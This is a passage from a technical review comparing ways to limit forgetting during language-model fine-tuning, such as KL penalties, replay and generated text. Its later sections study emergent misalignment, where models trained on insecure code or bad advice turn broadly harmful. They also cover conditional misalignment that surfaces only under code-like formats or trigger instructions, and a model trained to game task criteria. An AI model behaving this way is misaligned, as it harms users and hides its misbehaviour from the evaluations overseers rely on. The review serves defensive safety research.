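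These results show that a penalty on weights can prevent much of the forgetting without any old data, but not that it works better than constraining outputs on the earlier tasks' prompts. Luo and colleagues did not train with a KL penalty on those prompts, the remedy that follows from their bound, and they tested the usual KL penalty only with GRPO.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Luo and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Shenfeld and colleagues' *RL's Razor*, but the two papers mostly test different things. They say *RL's Razor* credits the KL penalty for part of reinforcement learning's advantage, although its language-model runs had no penalty. Luo and colleagues' results count against relying on the penalty, or on reinforcement learning alone, to prevent forgetting. But they don't report how well drift on each new task predicts forgetting, so they leave that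 correlation untested.

Training on a single new task can cause severe forgetting. In Luo and colleagues' 2B model, navigation accuracy fell from 54.8% to 27.8% after GRPO training on geometry, the task straight after navigation. The studies' results more likely differ because they measure the loss of different abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested general skills from the model's original training, whereas Luo and colleagues mainly tested skills that the model had learned a few hundred steps earlier. Newer skills may be easier to lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with fine-tuning mainly damaging the skills that had improved most in the last stage of the model's original training.

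Task similarity could also matter, but no experiment here varies it in a real language model. Chen and colleagues varied it in a simulation with one bell curve for old abilities and another for the new task. On-policy training could move the second curve to its target without disturbing the first, but it began to damage the first as they placed the target further away. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove for a similar model that on-policy training disturbs old behaviour less when old and new behaviour are further apart. These results are compatible because the simulation varied how far the new curve had to move, while the proof concerns the distance between old and new behaviour. Forgetting may therefore occur when a new skill requires a large change from the model's first attempts at it, or when it overlaps heavily with old skills. The proof also assumes that the training target includes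 the old behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone doesn't guarantee.

The studies also measure KL divergence differently. Its direction made little difference in ParityMNIST, where the R² was 0.96 one way and 0.93 the other, but nobody has repeated that comparison in these language models. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured drift on documents, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on answers to prompts. How a model continues a news story may be weak evidence of whether it can still follow instructions. The range of drift also matters, and Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training settings over many runs, which makes a strong correlation easier to detect than it is among six models.

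The strength of the penalty is almost unexplored in these experiments. Chen et al., Padmanabhan et al. and Luo et al. each report a single value between 0.04 and 0.1 for their language models. None applied the same penalty to text from outside the task.

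## Language models trained with a stronger penalty or with pre-training text

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of preventing forgetting in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. One is a stronger KL penalty on the task's own prompts, and the other is training on pre-training text alongside the task.

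### InstructGPT's two sweeps

Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with rewards from a second model that predicted which answers the labellers would prefer. This stage maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

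Here $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities under the current model and the model before this stage. The log ratio, averaged over the current model's own answers, is a KL divergence, so $\beta$ sets the strength of a KL penalty on task data. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, trains the model to predict passages $z$ from GPT-3's pre-training text.

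With the KL penalty alone, scores on several standard tests fell. The table gives results for the largest model (175 billion parameters) when each prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Test | GPT-3 | KL penalty only | KL penalty and pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
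| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The recovery was less complete without worked examples. DROP then fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and pre-training text brought it back only to 15.2.

To test whether a stronger penalty could recover the lost scores as well as pre-training text did, Ouyang and colleagues varied each coefficient on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A pre-training coefficient $\gamma$ of 20 or more recovered the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP with little loss of reward. Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times its default, never fully recovered them and significantly reduced the reward. The penalty in these runs was for diverging from the original GPT-3, the model whose scores they wanted to recover. However, the amount of pre-training text they settled on doubled the training time.

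Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pre-training distribution is critical for keeping the model's abilities. The result may be due to how few customer prompts resembled SQuADv2 and DROP, which ask questions about a supplied text. Only 2.6% of the prompts they categorised were of this kind. But the two sweeps differ in the loss as well as the data. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to its old ones, while the pre-training term continues to train it to predict text, and on HellaSwag the model ended up better than GPT-3. They did not try a KL penalty on the pre-training text, which would have separated the effect of the data from that of the loss.

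### How much pre-training text is needed

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how forgetting depends on the share of pre-training text in the fine-tuning mixture. They pre-trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including arXiv papers, emails and computer code, in 1,500 runs. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and pre-training text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture. They stopped each run where the loss on held-out task text was lowest and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pre-training text.

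Their fitted law is

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + \frac{A\,D^{b}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{a}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of fine-tuning tokens and $p$ the share of pre-training text. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of task data and shrinks with model size, and adding pre-training text has the same effect as making the model $1 + Bp$ times larger.

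Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% of pre-training text is enough to prevent forgetting, but their own constants imply that it only reduces forgetting. A share of 1% multiplies the middle term by $(1 + 0.01B)^{-a}$, which removes 51% of it for Wikipedia, 75% for arXiv papers and 96% for maths problems, with an average of 73% over the twelve kinds of text. The constant $E$, about 0.05, stays the same whatever the share. They attribute it to the fine-tuning learning rate, which is higher than the rate at the end of pre-training and undoes some of its benefit.

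For example, with 3 million tokens of arXiv papers, the law predicts that the smallest model's loss rises by about 0.37 without pre-training text and 0.14 with 1% pre-training text. For the largest model, the predicted rises are 0.08 and 0.07. The law's average error is 0.5% of the total loss, or 0.015 for a loss of 3, so it is barely precise enough to distinguish 0.08 from 0.07.

Only a small amount of pre-training text is needed. One run with 1% pre-training text reached its best point after about 600,000 tokens of it, with almost no loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. Reusing a much smaller set of text many times worked less well, because the model began to memorise it.

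Pre-training text can also help a model learn the fine-tuning task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) fine-tuned models with 150 million parameters on 4 million task tokens, keeping the total number of training steps fixed. With the best share of general web text, the models learned as much as they would have from 1.09 times as much task data for code, 1.49 times for maths and 1.87 times for instruction following. Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters, using public datasets in place of Llama's unreleased training data. Accuracy rose by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque.

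However, a lower loss on pre-training text does not always mean better abilities. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), adding pre-training text during reinforcement learning lowered that loss in all eight configurations, but the average score on general benchmarks changed by less than 0.7 points and reasoning accuracy fell in most comparisons. In *CapTrack* (2026), adding general data to legal training at a fixed training budget also had mixed effects on forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses the rise in loss on old text to decide when to train on more of it, and notes that this signal can only detect forgetting of abilities that the text represents.

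### Replay compared with a penalty on the same text

Replay means training on outside text with the ordinary next-token loss, which teaches the model to predict that text. A KL penalty on the same text instead keeps the model's predictions close to the old model's. Suppose the old model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the outside text uses them equally often. Replay pulls the model towards 0.5 and 0.5, whereas the penalty keeps it near 0.7 and 0.3. Replay can therefore teach the model something new, which may help or harm it. This may be why replaying another model's training text increased forgetting in Marek and colleagues' experiment on Verilog, while a penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

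If the old model generated the text, the two words appear 70% and 30% of the time, and both losses have the same minimum. Replay is still noisier, because each passage contains only one of the possible words, while the penalty uses all of the old model's probabilities.

Marek and colleagues also compared a KL penalty with replay on a model with 205 million parameters, which they pre-trained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on maths text. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, which worked about as well on generated text as on real pre-training text. Replay led to only slightly more forgetting. They gave both losses the same weight but did not match total compute, and unlike replay, the penalty needs a forward pass through the old model for each reference passage.

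A model with no spare capacity can't learn new data and keep its old behaviour, even with a penalty on the right text. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, which brought it close to the limit of what it could store. When they fine-tuned such heavily trained small models on Spanish, a strong penalty protected their English but kept them from reaching the target loss on Spanish. Larger models and models with less pre-training could reach the target loss and keep their English.

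*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) reports a similar penalty on outside prompts, but in training where a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. The researchers trained a student on maths problems and mixed in coding prompts on which it had to match the original model. This improved five of eight scores outside the training distribution and lowered accuracy on the training task by only 0.18 points. They call the method replay, but its target is the original model's behaviour. They compared it with training without a constraint, so the results don't show whether matching the original model on maths prompts would have worked too.

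### Text generated by the model itself

Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, compared generated text with real pre-training data on OLMo-1B, a language model whose training data is public. They generated the text by giving the model only the marker that begins a document and letting it continue. They fine-tuned the model on maths problems, using the same number of steps in every run that mixed in extra data. The table shows the average score on four groups of general tests and the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The extra data was the same size as the task data unless the table gives another amount.

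| Training | General tests | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Task data only | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With the model's own answers to the task's questions | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| With real pre-training text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| With generated text | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| With half as much generated text | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| With a weight penalty | 27.3 | 28.4 |

Using the model's own answers to the task's questions did little to preserve its behaviour on other data and made the task harder to learn, because it gave the model two conflicting answers to the same question.

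Generated text also beat real pre-training text, and Bansal and Sanghavi attribute this to noise in the real data. The evidence that generated text is generally better is weak. Their main comparison used the best amount of generated text but only one amount of real text, and almost all of the gap on general tests comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On the other three groups of tests, the two kinds of text scored within a point of each other. The weight penalty came within a point of the best run with generated text on both measures.

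They also fine-tuned a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Its accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, fell from 45.0% to 35.8% without generated text, but rose to 51.7% instead when they added it. Medical accuracy was also higher with generated text, at 52.5% compared with 48.1% without it. Generated text helped less on graduate-level science questions, where accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.4% with it and to 43.4% without it.

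Replaying text that imitates web pages may preserve the wrong behaviour in a chat model. *InstructReplay* (2026) instead replays the original model's own chat answers while teaching it new facts. Accuracy on a maths test fell by 0.2 points with these answers and by 4.3 points with the answers supplied in the dataset, which have a different style. The method used about ten times as many replayed tokens as tokens from the new facts, though training took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model.

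Such answers need prompts, and Marek and colleagues doubt that chat models can reliably write prompts, since chat training usually teaches only the answers. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) proposes giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, treating what it writes next as an instruction, and repeating this 100,000 times. Generated examples can also supplement original data, as in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, where the mixture included chat and reasoning examples that the unmodified model generated.

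### A public corpus and a penalty on task data

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested both remedies on the same models in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks with 1,000 examples each, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. For replay they used OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, because Qwen's training data is not available.

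The table averages the four models over seven runs per task. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks. Task gain is the rise in the score for similarity to the reference answers, which started at about 81.

| Web text per task example | Weight of KL penalty | Forgetting | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| None | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
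| None | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 passage | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 passage | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 passage | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 passages | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A KL penalty of 0.01 on the task data alone prevented 92% of the forgetting, compared with 65% for replaying one passage of web text per example. The penalty also takes less computation, since it needs one extra forward pass, while replay at this rate doubles the training computation. But the penalty reduced the task gain by more than a quarter, while replay reduced it by almost nothing. Using more web text without a penalty hardly helped. Forgetting was 4.6 points with three passages per example and 4.9 with seven.

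The best compromise combined a weak penalty with web text. At a penalty weight of 0.001, adding three passages per example cut forgetting from 8.4 to 2.0 points without reducing the gain on the task. Outside images had a similar benefit in the vision experiments, where they let the model learn the task more freely. Riemer and colleagues define the penalty on fine-tuning examples and describe replay as adding examples to that set, so the combined runs may also have penalised drift on the web text. If so, these runs don't isolate the effect of replay.

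Generated text did not help in these experiments because Riemer and colleagues could not get the models to produce enough variety. This result conflicts with Bansal and Sanghavi's, possibly because the two groups prompted their models differently.

The penalty on task data worked for Riemer and colleagues, but in InstructGPT even a penalty 100 times the default did not restore the lost scores. One likely reason is that Riemer and colleagues' tasks required little change, so a model could learn much of the task while staying close to its old outputs, whereas InstructGPT's training was meant to change how the model answered almost any request. The experiments also differ in training method and in the abilities tested. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a KL penalty unreliable even in supervised fine-tuning when the task was to learn new facts.

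## Emergent misalignment, with penalties on task data against added general data

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave harmfully in many other settings. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under diverse conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it occurred consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

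Emergent misalignment may occur partly because the model forgets the good conduct it learned in safety training. The model may also learn a new, general tendency to give harmful answers. In both cases its answers to unrelated questions drift from the original model's, so a penalty on that drift is a natural defence.

### Four harmful tasks

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models through an online service. The company doesn't know what customers will teach the models, so a defence has to prevent broad harm without blocking ordinary tasks.

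The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The four training sets of 5,400 examples each were insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the task, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

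They also asked 30 held-out questions from each task. Here a high rate of harmful answers counts as success, because it shows that the model still learned the task with the defence in place. The test is demanding because the defence has to allow harmful answers in one subject and prevent them in all others.

The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four tasks. The general examples are ordinary, harmless requests with helpful answers. They amount to 5% of the task data and are mixed evenly through the training data.

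| Defence | Misaligned on other questions | Incoherent on other questions | Misaligned on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning without a defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty on task data | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS on task data | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| General examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| General examples answered by the model itself | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
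| Selected general examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The exact rates depend on the scoring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that applying a different judge or threshold to the same answers substantially changes measured misalignment. Most results in the table also come from single training runs. The large differences are probably real, but a one-point gap between two defences is weak evidence that one is better.

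### Penalties on the harmful examples

The KL penalty compares the original and fine-tuned models' predictions only on the harmful training examples. It reduced misalignment on other questions by an average of 91.5% in the smaller model and 92.9% in the larger one, and it kept answers coherent. Applying the penalty to task data was therefore enough to preserve most of the model's behaviour on questions outside the task.

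One likely reason is that these tasks test the behaviour that needs protecting. A network's responses to satellite photographs reveal little about how it responds to traffic signs, but a model's responses to requests for medical advice show whether it gives harmful answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They compared how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the directions of change. In terms of the coverage argument, the task data covered many of the directions that mattered on other data.

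With a weight of 0.1, the penalty removed nine tenths of the increase in misalignment on other questions, but the model also learned only about half as much of the task. At 0.03, the model learned nearly all of the task (34.4% harmful answers), but misalignment on other questions was still 10.7%. At 0.3, that misalignment almost disappeared, but so did most of the learning, with harmful answers on the task at 4.5%.

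The researchers applied LDIFS, the feature penalty that had protected CLIP, to every fifth layer. It had almost no effect on emergent misalignment at any of the five weights they tried, from 0.01 to 1.0. It didn't reduce learning on the task either, so the penalty was probably too weak to constrain anything, and a stronger one might work. Mukhoti and colleagues had used a weight of 10 for CLIP, although weights for such different networks are not directly comparable.

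An earlier version of the study also tested SafeLoRA, which needs no reference data. After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects some of the weight changes onto the difference between the model's weights before and after its original chat training. It reduced misalignment on other questions only to 10.8%.

Training less is another option that needs no extra data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually master the task before they become misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. *In-Training Defenses* used one learning rate throughout, so its comparison doesn't show how much a penalty adds when the learning rate is lower.

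### Tasks that a KL penalty blocks

To test whether the defences interfere with harmless tasks, the researchers built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. In the first altered version, + means multiplication and × means addition, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Two further versions change all four symbols. The original model scored between 0% and 1% on the altered versions, and plain fine-tuning raised this to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty at 0.1, the model stayed at 0% to 1%. It still learned ordinary arithmetic, scoring 48.2% compared with 37.0% after plain fine-tuning. Neither LDIFS nor adding 5% general examples prevented the model from learning the altered versions.

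The KL penalty is larger when the old model gave the fine-tuning answer a very low probability. Suppose training raises an answer's probability to 0.9. If the old probability was 0.01, as it might be for bad but plausible advice, the KL divergence weighted by the new probabilities is about 3.8. If the old probability was one in a million, as it might be for "8" after "4 + 2 =", the divergence is about 12.1. The penalty measures how far the model moves from the old one, whether or not the change is harmful, so it discourages strange arithmetic more strongly than bad advice.

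This does not fully explain why the model learned nothing. If both losses were averaged over tokens, a penalty weight of 0.1 would still let the one-in-a-million answer reach a probability of nearly 0.7. The actual penalty was probably stronger, perhaps because the code sums the divergence over all the tokens in an answer. Penalty weights from different papers are hard to compare because some may sum the divergence and others average it.

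The problem did not appear on a more realistic task. The researchers trained the model to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored 0%, plain fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6%. The answers are passages from the supplied text, so the original model may have assigned them a fairly high probability even in a language it handled poorly.

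Reinforcement learning gave an intermediate result. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems without a penalty raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. Accuracy reached 87.7% with a KL penalty of 0.1, 78.3% with 0.3, and 61.3% with 1.0, which was lower than before training. With 5% general examples instead of a penalty, it reached 91.3%.

### Adding general examples

Mixing in general examples is a form of replay that uses examples of good behaviour instead of pre-training text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding 5% of such data prevented almost as much misalignment as the KL penalty and did not impede learning of the task. The main advantage of outside data was that it restricted learning less, as in the experiments on CLIP and on Riemer and colleagues' writing tasks.

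Raising the share of general examples from 1% to 50% further reduced misalignment on other questions, from 10.1% to 0.4%, but increased the share of incoherent answers from 12.1% to 26.4%. Having the original model write the general answers reduced incoherence. In the 32-billion-parameter model, with 5% general examples, incoherence was 1.8% with the model's own answers and 7.4% with the dataset's, while misalignment was nearly the same (5.1% and 5.2%). Training on the dataset's answers teaches the model an unfamiliar style as well as good conduct, as also happened when other researchers replayed text from outside sources.

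The best variant, Interleaving++, chooses general examples by scoring each candidate with the original model and with several versions that earlier training made misaligned. It prefers examples that the misaligned versions predict much worse than the original does, since these should teach the most about how the misaligned versions differ from the original. It also removes examples in which the assistant refuses a request.

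Selection alone did not help at 5%. Misalignment was 2.3% with selected examples and 2.2% with unselected ones in the smaller model, and 11.3% and 5.2% in the larger one. Removing refusals as well lowered misalignment to 1.0% in the smaller model and 4.5% in the larger. The published comparisons don't include a run that only removes refusals, so much of the benefit might come from that simpler step. The full method looked better with more data. At 50%, misalignment in the larger model was 0.3%, compared with 1.0% for unselected examples.

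Scoring adds little compute for a company that fine-tunes many models. The researchers estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples with four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the roughly 80 GPU-hours needed for 100 fine-tuning runs. Scoring would nearly double the compute for someone doing a single run, who would also need the three misaligned models. Adding the general examples lengthens training by 5%.

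Added data work less well when they come from the same narrow subject as the harmful data. *In-Training Defenses* notes that in Wang and colleagues' experiments, making 10% of the data safe greatly reduced misalignment for code, but an even mixture of correct and harmful medical advice could still cause it. Examples from many subjects show the model more clearly than correct medical advice does that users don't want harmful advice in general.

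### A KL penalty computed on other subjects

A KL penalty can also be computed on the general data, which separates the choice of data from the choice of loss. *In-Training Defenses* discusses work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who used this approach to teach a model to give bad advice only on medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

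The first attempt mixed in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Below that share, it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broad misalignment well. Reducing general misalignment to zero required twelve good examples for every bad one, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Mixing in data alone therefore failed to produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine.

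GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as similar questions and answers on other subjects, such as finance, to provide data for the penalty. The model trained on the bad medical advice as before, while a KL penalty kept its predictions on the rewritten examples close to the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. In *In-Training Defenses*, a KL penalty on the task data cut harmful medical answers from 51.7% to 35.8% and left 1.6% misalignment elsewhere. The two studies used different models and data, but the difference in their results is what the theory predicts, because a penalty on other subjects doesn't oppose the task directly.

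The narrow behaviour needed a larger change in weights than the broad behaviour and still fitted the training data less well. Random changes to the learned weights also damaged the narrow behaviour more. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned again. The penalty therefore has to stay in place for as long as training on the harmful data continues.

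Broadly misaligned models also drifted about twice as far from the original model as narrowly misaligned ones did, on both medical and general questions. This helps to explain how a penalty on the task data can work. The broad solution incurs a larger KL penalty than the narrow one on the medical questions, so the penalty favours the narrow solution even when it is computed without any general questions.

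Turner, Soligo and colleagues' result from mixing in general data seems to conflict with *In-Training Defenses*, where adding 5% general data worked. The two studies used different kinds of general data, which may explain the conflict. Turner, Soligo and colleagues added good advice on other subjects, similar in form to the medical advice, while *In-Training Defenses* added varied requests. The models and the questions on the task also differed.

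Other experiments on Qwen3-8B support using a penalty on the general data. A KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful and harmless chat gave a better balance between learning bad medical advice and behaving well elsewhere than training on the same examples. Qwen3-8B did not generate the answers in those examples, so training on them probably taught it an unfamiliar style, as replaying outside text can.

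The subject of the added examples also matters. Training a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, on data where the user's proposed answers were always right, made it more likely to agree with wrong answers. Adding examples in which an assistant corrects a user helped mainly on subjects close to those examples. On questions about greatest common divisors, only corrections on that same subject prevented the increase in agreement with wrong answers.

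### Constraining only the harmful directions

A KL penalty resists all change in a model's predictions. Several methods instead try to block only the internal changes that lead to harm, so that the model can still learn unusual tasks.

The persona vector defence adds a fixed vector associated with malicious answers to the model's activations at one layer throughout training, then removes it afterwards. While the vector is present, the model already leans towards harmful answers, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. This gave the lowest misalignment in the table on other questions, 0.8%, but harmful answers to legal questions fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, so the model had hardly learned that task. In the reinforcement learning test on maths, the same strength of steering cut accuracy to 38.3%. But it improved the score on the Faroese questions from 40.7% to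 48.9%, and the researchers don't know why.

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) removes directions instead of adding one. Its developers first look for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts. They use either principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features of which only a few are active at once. A researcher examines the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out those concerned with, for example, crime, violence or secrets. If the columns of $U$ are the chosen directions, perpendicular to one another and of length 1, fine-tuning then replaces each activation vector $h$ with

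$$h - UU^\top h$$

The model can no longer use these directions to fit the training data, so it has to find another way to learn the task.

CAFT needs no examples of the questions on which the model might misbehave, or of good answers to them. It finds its directions from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's responses to generic chat prompts. With principal component analysis, CAFT reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples left much more misalignment at the same level of insecure coding, so CAFT does more than slow down learning. Randomly chosen directions also worked less well than those researchers picked.

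The method depends on finding directions that a person can interpret, which takes a lot of work and sometimes fails. The model might also learn the unwanted behaviour through directions that nobody removed. The method's developers think that examples of good behaviour, where available, would probably work better against emergent misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, turn the same idea into a feature penalty on task data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice or insecure code and used a sparse autoencoder to choose a small set of features. Each feature had to pass two tests: strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. If $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $K^+$ and $K^-$ are the features that rise and fall with misalignment, the penalty for one token is

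$$\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{old}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\, z_k^{\text{old}} - z_k)^2$$

The penalty applies only when the selected features move in the harmful direction. Averaged over six tasks, it cut misalignment by 93% and task performance by only 4.1%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The features came from the finance task alone, but penalising them also worked for the other tasks.

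This result suggests that a feature penalty can work with only narrow task data if it targets the right features. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu found those features using 44 general prompts from outside the task data and an already misaligned model. Misalignment also returned when they trained for much longer. Their evidence suggests that the model had begun to use other features or layers, which the penalty doesn't constrain because it covers only a few chosen features at one layer.

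### Behaviour that added data can hide

Most of these results rely on a short list of general questions. A model can answer them well and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, 25.0% of answers were misaligned with 90% insecure code, and 22.3% with only 20%. Training on chat after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, 0.41% of answers in the code-like format were misaligned, still about ten times the rate without that format.

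Inoculation prompting can leave the same kind of problem. This defence adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as its default. *In-Training Defenses* reports that it reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's misalignment on other questions from 30.3% to 4.5%, while harmful answers on the task fell only from 44.4% to 31.7%. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can later trigger misalignment, as can harmless instructions with similar wording. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers rather than another model's roughly halved the misalignment under the original instruction, from 21.6% to 11.6%.

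In these cases the harmful data alone would have caused broad misalignment, and the added data confined it to certain prompts. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can also strengthen a behaviour that the flawed data alone hardly teach. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for its tasks, with the same instruction in every example. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, only slightly more than the original model's 4.3%. When they added clean answers to similar tasks, without the instruction, to the training data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed about the same as the original model's.

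Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the flawed data, the kind of task and the shared instruction always occur together, so the model can't learn which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't, which leaves the instruction as the cue. Less similar data had a weaker effect, with misalignment between 6.0% and 9.7% when the matching examples were replaced by one of four common datasets of general instructions, science questions, programming or maths. General examples of the kind used for interleaving may therefore carry less of this risk than clean examples from the task's own subject, but the experiments are small and don't establish a safe choice.

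Testing a model trained on the flawed data alone would have missed this effect, and so would testing the final model with ordinary prompts. A fair test of a defence has to use the model trained on the whole mixture and include general questions that borrow the format, wording or instructions of the training data. *In-Training Defenses* tested general questions and questions from each task. Its published results do not include general questions in the style of the task, so its figures for interleaving may overstate how much misalignment the added data removed.

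Turner, Soligo and colleagues found another way a defence can look better than it is. Some models trained with a weak KL penalty on data about other subjects gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers multiplied the learned weight change by a constant. The penalty had therefore only kept the misalignment too weak to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling the weight change did not make misalignment appear.

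Superficial differences between datasets can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly. A test of interleaving should therefore use general examples that match the harmful ones in length and format, at least in some runs.

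A KL penalty on task data may have an advantage here, because it acts on prompts that resemble the training data, where conditional misalignment appears. A penalty on data about other subjects lets the model change on those prompts. None of these experiments compares the two penalties on general questions that imitate the training data, which would be the most direct test of whether either penalty removes the misalignment or only confines it to such prompts.
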